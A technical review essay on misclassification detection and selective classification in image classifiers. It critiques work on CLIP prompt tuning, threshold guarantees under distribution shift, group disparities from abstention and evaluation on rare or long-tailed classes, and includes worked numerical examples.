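We can't tell from this what happened, but the Sketch results can't count as evidence about domain shift until someone publishes the accuracies or reruns the test.

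#### What counts as right on ImageNet-O

ImageNet-O poses a more basic problem, because if an image belongs to none of the 1,000 classes that CLIP can choose from, every answer is wrong. AUROC compares wrong predictions with right ones, so it would be undefined. Yet the AURC columns imply that CoOp was right on about 42% of the images and FSMisD on about 44%. Zeng and colleagues must have used some rule to decide which predictions counted as right, but they don't state it. They describe both ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O as containing 200 ImageNet categories, but then write that both test categories outside the original training data.

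The rule matters because FSMisD's largest gain under shift is on ImageNet-O, where its FPR95 is six points lower than CoOp's. Without the rule, readers can't tell whether FSMisD is better at detecting misclassified objects or unknown ones. LoCoOp, which was designed for unknown classes, has the highest AUROC of the three methods on ImageNet-O, at 76.37%, but trails CoOp on ordinary ImageNet. This pattern would make sense if ImageNet-O is closer to a test of out-of-distribution detection.

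#### Are cartoons new to CLIP?

ImageNet-R may differ greatly from the data used to train CLIP's learned prompts but much less from the data used to train its encoders. The prompts are learned from a few photographs per class, while the encoders were trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web, where cartoons, paintings and drawings are common.

The results are consistent with CLIP having seen similar images in pre-training. CoOp's AUROC is more than five points higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet, and its implied accuracy is four points higher, whereas the accuracy of Luo and colleagues' ImageNet-trained transformer fell to 16% on stylised images. But that transformer was tested on different images from those in ImageNet-R, and ImageNet-R could be easier simply because it has only 200 classes. Separating the two explanations would require searching the pre-training data for similar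 images, or comparing models pre-trained with and without them.

This distinction matters for hospitals because scans from a new machine are likely to be rarer on the web than cartoons of dogs. Good results on ImageNet-R are therefore weak evidence that a tuned CLIP would work well on those scans, and Zeng and colleagues did not test a shift like the change of hospital in Camelyon.

### Why a threshold loses its guarantee

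AUROC and AURC describe a ranking, but a deployed system also needs a threshold, and users often want a guarantee with it, for instance that at most 5% of accepted predictions are wrong. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, shows how to get one from labelled images that played no part in training. Suppose that a threshold accepts m of these images and k of the accepted predictions are wrong. The upper bound on the true error rate is the rate at which k or fewer errors would occur with only a small probability δ. If k is zero, the bound is

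1 − δ^(1/m).

With a single threshold fixed in advance and δ = 5%, certifying an error rate of at most 5% requires 59 accepted images with no errors. Gogulapati compared 315 combinations of five scores, 21 thresholds per score and three sizes of labelled set. He divided δ by 315 so that all the bounds would hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, which raises the requirement to 171 images.

He applied this to a ResNet-18 with 92.92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With 250 labelled images, the best entropy threshold accepted 178 of them without an error, which gives an upper bound of 4.80% on the error rate. It accepted 70.84% of the test images, with 0.65% errors. With 1,000 labelled images, the system could accept 84.82% of the test images, with 2.05% errors. MSP did almost exactly as well. Adding the distance between an image's features and the average for its predicted class lowered AUROC from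 92.4% to 88.1%, and with 250 labelled images he couldn't certify the 5% limit at any threshold on this combined score. The experiment used one training run.

Despite its name, *ShiftGuard* includes no shifted images, and Gogulapati states that the guarantee covers only new images from the same source as the labelled ones. If a hospital set its threshold on 1,000 images from its current scanner and then bought a new one, the guarantee would not cover the new scanner's images.

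| | Familiar images | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls and errors become more confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions | 900 | 600 | 600 |
| Right predictions accepted | 810 (90%) | 540 (90%) | 480 (80%) |
| Wrong predictions | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 20 (20%) | 80 (20%) | 200 (50%) |
| Coverage | 83% | 62% | 68% |
| Errors among accepted predictions | 2.4% | 12.9% | 29.4% |

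In the middle column, the detector still accepts 90% of right predictions and 20% of wrong ones, and if the same holds at every threshold, AUROC hasn't changed. But there are four times as many errors, so the error rate among accepted predictions rises from 2.4% to 12.9%. A detector can therefore pass a test of AUROC under shift and still exceed the error rate its users were promised. In the last column the ranking is also worse, and almost a third of the accepted predictions are wrong.

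The hospital could notice the fall in coverage without any labels. But coverage is higher in the last column than in the middle one, so it doesn't measure the danger. To restore the guarantee, the hospital has to label images from the new scanner and set the threshold again. If the true error rate among accepted predictions were 1%, a single fixed threshold would have a 55% chance of making no errors on 59 accepted images, so it would be sensible to label a few hundred. The labeling takes the same effort for a retrained classifier, a tuned CLIP and a post-hoc score.

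### When errors stay confident

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) define the selective classification gap as the shortfall in accuracy, at each coverage, of a classifier with a confidence score relative to one with a perfect ranking. The average of this gap over all coverages equals E-AURC.

They derive an upper limit on this gap by adding terms for noisy labels, a classifier too simple for the task, bad ranking and the limited number of test images, plus an allowance for imperfect training and for shift. The shift term depends on how much the average of some function of the images can differ between the training and test data. Since this is only an upper limit, a large shift makes a large gap possible but not certain.

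Their experiments include artificial two-dimensional data, corrupted CIFAR-10 images and Camelyon slides from a hospital outside the training set. The gap widens under shift in each case, and from this they conclude that the classifiers become confidently wrong and that abstaining no longer isolates the easy images. The wider gap doesn't quite establish this, because the gap can widen even when the ranking is as good as before. In the scanner example, the familiar images have a gap of 2.4 points at the chosen threshold. In the middle column, where only accuracy falls, perfect ranking would make 600 of the 620 accepted predictions right instead of 540, a gap of 9.7 points. Measuring AUROC on the shifted images would show how much of the widening comes from the ranking.

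They recommend pairing abstention with a way of detecting the shift or with training that anticipates it. Their theory also explains why adjusting the scores, a common remedy, is too weak. Any adjustment that preserves the order of the scores leaves the same predictions above the threshold at each coverage, so it can't reduce the gap. Temperature scaling can change the order, but on CIFAR-100 it left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five networks reduced the gap the most.

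In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to the adaptation that Zeng and colleagues propose. They froze 16 image encoders and trained only a small classifier on top of each. Eight encoders had been trained on satellite or aerial images and seven on ordinary photographs, and one was an untrained baseline. They used four sets of labelled satellite and aerial images, then added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur at five strengths.

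Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% under clouds of medium strength and 15% under the heaviest. The classifiers remained overconfident. Rejecting the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence helped on clean images, but the benefit shrank to about zero as the damage increased, and rejection slightly lowered accuracy for a few encoders. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that abstaining can't avoid errors made with such high confidence.

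Part of that decline follows from the low accuracy itself. When accuracy is 34%, rejecting one prediction in ten would raise it to at most 37.8%, even with a perfect score that rejected only errors, because 56 of the remaining 90 predictions per 100 would still be wrong. At 15% accuracy, the maximum is 16.7%. A user in this position would have to reject most predictions, and the benefit of rejecting one in ten is little evidence of whether that would work.

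E-AURC takes every coverage level into account, and its values support the argument better when rescaled so that 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one.

| Images | Accuracy | E-AURC (thousandths) | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 38 | 0.26 |
| Clouds, medium | 34% | 187 | 0.51 |
| Clouds, heaviest | 15% | 201 | 0.71 |
| Motion blur, strongest | 47% | 148 | 0.42 |

The rescaled values are rough because they apply the formula to averages over encoders and datasets. They suggest that the ranking gets much worse, beyond what the fall in accuracy alone would cause. They also suggest that confidence is still somewhat useful at medium strength, so saying that abstaining fails there would be an overstatement. The heaviest clouds cover the whole image, and a person probably couldn't name the scene either.

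Common remedies did little. Lehmann and colleagues fitted a temperature on 400 clean images to correct the confidence scores, as a user without labels for shifted images would have to. Under medium clouds, the average gap between confidence and accuracy for the satellite encoders was 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after. Averaging five classifiers helped somewhat in most cases. A Gaussian-process classifier, which also estimates its own uncertainty, roughly halved the gap under heavy clouds but tripled it on clean images.

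Pre-training encoders on satellite images, the kind they were tested on, didn't help either. On clean images, they were as accurate and as well calibrated as encoders pre-trained on photographs. Under every kind of damage, the satellite encoders became more overconfident on average. For these encoders, 14% of test images had an unusually large change in features, a wrong answer and a confidence above 0.9, compared with 6% for the photograph encoders. Lehmann and colleagues found that the satellite encoders' features changed less overall when the image was damaged, which might leave the classifier on top with no signal of the damage. They present this link only as a correlation, and one satellite encoder, Panopticon, had equally stable features and the fewest confident errors of all. The two groups also differ in architecture and size.

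These encoders are not CLIP, and the test used artificial clouds rather than images from a new hospital, but FSMisD also freezes its encoders. If the frozen features barely change when the images do, tuning the prompts on clean examples gives the score no new way to detect the change.

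## What average scores hide about rare classes

Another reason to move beyond small benchmarks, according to Zeng and colleagues, is that real data can include rare classes with very few images. A score computed over a whole test set would hardly show whether a detector works on such a class.

With 16 images per class, FSMisD makes 13,995 errors on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Suppose four of those errors are in one class. If the detector goes from catching all four to catching none, the share of errors it catches falls by 4/13,995, or 0.03 percentage points, and AUROC falls by at most the same amount. AURC, which gives the most weight to confident errors, would rise by at most about 0.8 thousandths, from 100.6 to 101.4, even if all four errors moved to the top of the ranking.

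Scoring a rare class by itself doesn't help much, because it has so few errors. If a detector catches all five errors in a class, the 95% interval for its true catch rate still runs from about 48% to 100%, since a detector that catches only 48% of errors would catch five in a row about once in 40 tries. FSMisD makes 14 errors in an average ImageNet class, and catching seven of them would give an interval from 23% to 77%.

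### Three kinds of rarity

A class can be rare in the training data, in the test data or in use. Having few training images can make the classifier worse at recognising the class. If only the test images are few, the classifier is unaffected, but its error rate on the class is hard to measure.

A classifier's predictions of a class are less trustworthy when that class is rarer in use than in the test set. A hospital could collect thousands of old scans of an uncommon disease for training and testing, but then see the disease in only one patient in 10,000. Suppose the disease is one of ten equally large classes in the test set, and the classifier recognises 90% of its cases but also mistakes 2% of all other scans for it. In the test, 83% of the classifier's predictions of the disease are right. In use, only about one in 220 is right, even though the classifier and the appearance of the scans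 have not changed. A confidence threshold that the hospital chose on the balanced test set could let through far more false alarms than expected.

The standard benchmarks have no rare classes, and few-shot tuning keeps the classes balanced by giving each one the same number of images. Zeng and colleagues found that FSMisD's AUROC is only 1.22 points lower with one image per class than with 16, but they didn't test a class with one image alongside classes with hundreds. CLIP's pre-training might help with such a class, though a disease that is rare in hospitals is probably also rare on the web.

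### Abstaining can help the average and harm a group

Some of the clearest evidence concerns groups of images rather than classes. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text in which the label tends to go with an irrelevant feature, such as the land or water background in Waterbirds. They trained ordinary classifiers, made them abstain on their least confident predictions, and measured accuracy for each combination of label and feature.

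Abstaining raised average accuracy on all five datasets, but it didn't always help the worst group. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour and gender is the irrelevant feature, the worst group's accuracy fell as the classifier abstained more. On Waterbirds, chest X-rays and online comments, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, abstaining on half of all predictions raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but it raised the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%.

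Jones and colleagues explain this using the margin, which is the classifier's confidence when its prediction is right, and minus that confidence when it is wrong. With a confidence threshold τ, the classifier abstains whenever the margin lies between −τ and τ. The researchers prove that as the classifier abstains more, a group's accuracy rises steadily if it starts at 50% or above, and falls steadily if it starts below 50%. The proof assumes that the group's margins have a symmetric distribution and that the logarithm of the cumulative distribution is concave below the mean, as it is for bell curves.

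The table shows this calculation for two invented groups. Margins in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 1 for the common group and −0.25 for the rare one.

| | Share of images | Accuracy without abstaining | Accuracy at τ = 1 | Coverage at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common group | 95% | 84.1% | 95.6% | 52.3% |
| Rare group | 5% | 40.1% | 31.8% | 33.2% |
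| All images | 100% | 81.9% | 93.6% | 51.3% |

Someone who saw only the last row would conclude that abstaining works very well.

A group that starts above 50% can still fall further behind. Jones and colleagues compare each classifier with a reference that accepts the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but picks them at random, ignoring the groups. If the worst group starts above 50%, the classifier can do at least as well as this reference for that group at every threshold only if

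f(others) / f(worst) ≤ error rate of others / error rate of worst,

where f is the density of margins at zero, meaning how common borderline predictions are. If the worst group has 30% errors and the others 5%, borderline predictions have to be at least six times as common in the worst group. For two bell curves of equal width, they are only about 3.4 times as common. The condition gets harder to meet as the gap in error rates grows.

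This suggests reducing the gap before abstaining. Jones and colleagues did so with group DRO, a training method that minimises the worst group's loss. Abstaining then consistently improved that group's accuracy, at close to the reference's rate. Group DRO requires each training image's group, which is often unknown, but if the groups are classes, the ordinary labels are enough. Zeng and colleagues don't consider this argument for changing how a classifier is trained.

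Using a pre-trained model doesn't avoid the problem. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested two versions of CLIP and a related model, SigLIP, without tuning. Their main score was the gap between the top two logits, which ranks the two-class Waterbirds images exactly as MSP does. With a threshold meant to accept 80% of images, coverage of the least accepted group was 13 to 22 percentage points below overall coverage. None of the models had trained on Waterbirds, so its uneven training set can't be the cause.

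Switching to the largest logit reduced this gap to between 4 and 6 points, but raised the overall error rate among accepted predictions by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On NICO++, which has photographs of 60 categories in six contexts, the same switch raised the worst context's error rate by 5.4 to 6.6 points, so neither score was better on both datasets. For OpenAI's CLIP, switching was no better on NICO++ than mixing random noise into the original score.

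### Detection after training on uneven classes

Researchers have also made uneven versions of CIFAR by removing training images. In CIFAR-10-LT (for "long-tailed") with an imbalance ratio of 100, the largest class has 5,000 images and the smallest 50. In CIFAR-100-LT, the numbers are 500 and 5. By convention, the test sets stay balanced.

*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* combines CRL and FMFP with LA, CDT and VS, three methods designed for uneven classes. The table gives AUROC in percent.

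| Method for uneven classes | CIFAR-10-LT, alone | With CRL | With FMFP | CIFAR-100-LT, alone | With CRL | With FMFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LA | 84.52 | 85.30 | 86.41 | 78.46 | 78.74 | 80.02 |
| CDT | 83.76 | 83.91 | 85.57 | 78.27 | 77.88 | 79.64 |
| VS | 84.47 | 83.98 | 86.21 | 78.20 | 78.29 | 79.49 |

CRL mostly loses the advantage it had on the balanced datasets. Its effect on AUROC ranges from −0.49 to +0.78 points, and AURC gets worse in five of the six comparisons, though most of these differences are small compared with the spread between runs. FMFP still adds 1.29 to 1.89 points of AUROC and raises accuracy by 1.8 to 3.3 points, so a balanced test would have been a good guide to its benefits but not to CRL's.

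Zhu and colleagues suggest that CRL fails because the classifier learns the rare classes so poorly that even its correct predictions on them have low confidence and look like errors. If so, the detector may be flagging rare-class images in general rather than the misclassified ones, and this can still produce a high pooled AUROC. Suppose a classifier gets 95 of 100 common-class images right, but only 40 of 100 rare-class images. A score that gives every common-class image 0.9 and every rare-class image 0.5 can't separate right from wrong predictions within either group, yet its pooled AUROC is 81%, not far below the figures for CIFAR-10-LT in the table. Zhu and colleagues report only pooled scores, so we can't tell how much of their AUROC comes from this effect.

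The same experiments show that low accuracy alone doesn't make abstaining harmful. With LA, the CIFAR-100-LT classifier is 41.69% accurate, but its AURC is 347, better than the 583 expected from random scores. Its margins are evidently not symmetric, since symmetric margins would make confident predictions less accurate than the average. So if a rare class has an accuracy below 50%, that accuracy won't necessarily fall when the system abstains.

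A more recent method, MoDEX (Yoon and Kim, 2026), assigns a separate expert to each class to limit the influence of the common ones. Each expert outputs a distribution over possible class probabilities, and learned weights combine these outputs. The confidence score is the entropy of the combined probabilities, with low entropy meaning high confidence. *Courtroom Analogy*, the MoDEX paper, measures detection by the area under the precision-recall curve for finding correct predictions. On balanced CIFAR-10, MoDEX scores 99.18%, only 0.08 points above the next-best method. On CIFAR-10-LT with an imbalance ratio of 100, it scores 91.90%, while the next-best method scores 85.99%.

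Part of this larger lead comes from MoDEX's higher accuracy. Random scores would give an area equal to the accuracy, which is 71.53% for MoDEX and 63.73% for the next-best method. MoDEX closes 72% of the gap between random and perfect, and the next-best method closes 61%. By the same calculation, a competing method with an accuracy of 42.62% closes 70%, so more of MoDEX's advantage may come from better classification than from better ranking. These scores are pooled over all classes.

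Yoon and Kim give an example of an error on a rare class, a picture of a ship that could pass for an airplane. By the usual formula for CIFAR-10-LT, the training set would contain 5,000 airplanes and about 83 ships. Evidential deep learning, an older method, classified the ship as an airplane with high confidence, so a confidence threshold would probably accept the error. One picture can't show how common such errors are, but together with Zhu and colleagues' explanation, it suggests that a detector could both flag correct predictions on rare classes and accept wrong ones.

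Yoon and Kim also note that uneven training makes rare classes harder to tell from unknown ones, and *MARVEL* (2026) describes the same problem in medical imaging. FSMisD's clearest strength is detecting unknown classes, so it would be worth checking whether it also flags too many images of rare classes.

Datasets made uneven by removing images from some classes may not resemble naturally uneven ones. The wildlife photographs in iWildCam are a more realistic test, but Jaeger and colleagues' AURC figures for iWildCam combine all the classes, so the common classes dominate.

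### Reporting results by class

Sahoo and colleagues apply one threshold to all images, then report coverage and the error rate among accepted predictions for each group. Both are necessary, because a system can achieve a low error rate on a group by rejecting almost all of its images. They add a 95% interval and give no error rate for a group with fewer than 25 accepted images. That minimum still leaves considerable uncertainty, since the upper end of the interval is 13% even when there are no errors on 25 accepted images.

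Reporting only the worst class can be misleading when there are many classes. At the threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions, FSMisD catches about 32% of its ImageNet errors. If every class had 14 errors and FSMisD had the same 32% chance of catching each one, it would still miss every error in about four of the 1,000 classes by chance. Combining classes of similar frequency is safer. *Solving Long-tailed Recognition with Deep Realistic Taxonomic Classifier* (2020) does this for a classifier that can give a broader label when it is unsure of the exact class. At equal rejection rates on CIFAR-100-LT, that classifier did better than an ordinary classifier with rejection on classes with few training images and about as well on the others, a difference that an average over all classes would have hidden.

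Collecting enough errors on a rare class to measure a detector's catch rate can be expensive. If the class makes up one input in 10,000 and the classifier gets 30% of those images wrong, finding 100 errors takes about 3.3 million inputs. At one cent per label, that would cost about $33,000. Even with 100 errors, an estimated catch rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way. A hospital could save money by taking confirmed cases from its archive, but it could use these to measure only how often the classifier misses the disease, not how often it raises a false alarm.

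*Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues, 2021) reduces the number of labels needed by choosing which images to label. It estimates how likely each image is to belong to the rare class, then gives the most informative images a higher chance of being selected for labeling. To correct for this, an image with 20 times the usual chance of selection counts one twentieth as much. The new labels improve the estimates, and the process repeats. On ImageNet and iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, the method needed as few as a tenth of the labels that other methods did.

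With as few as 100 labels, the method estimated the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, with a variance of 0.005. That is a standard deviation of 0.07, so the estimate could easily be off by 0.1. The method also concentrates on images that the classifier scores highly for the rare class. Poms and colleagues acknowledge that this can undercount the rare-class images that the classifier misses. A ship that it confidently classifies as an airplane is one example.

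FSMisD, a few-shot method, learns from 16 images per class, which leaves about 1,265 labelled ImageNet training images per class for testing, though Zeng and colleagues did not use them. At FSMisD's error rate, these images would provide about 350 errors per class, enough to measure a catch rate of 32% to within about 5 points. They can't fairly test a classifier retrained on all of ImageNet, because it has already learned from them. One could tune FSMisD with one image per class for some classes and 16 per class for the rest, then compare the two groups without labelling more images.
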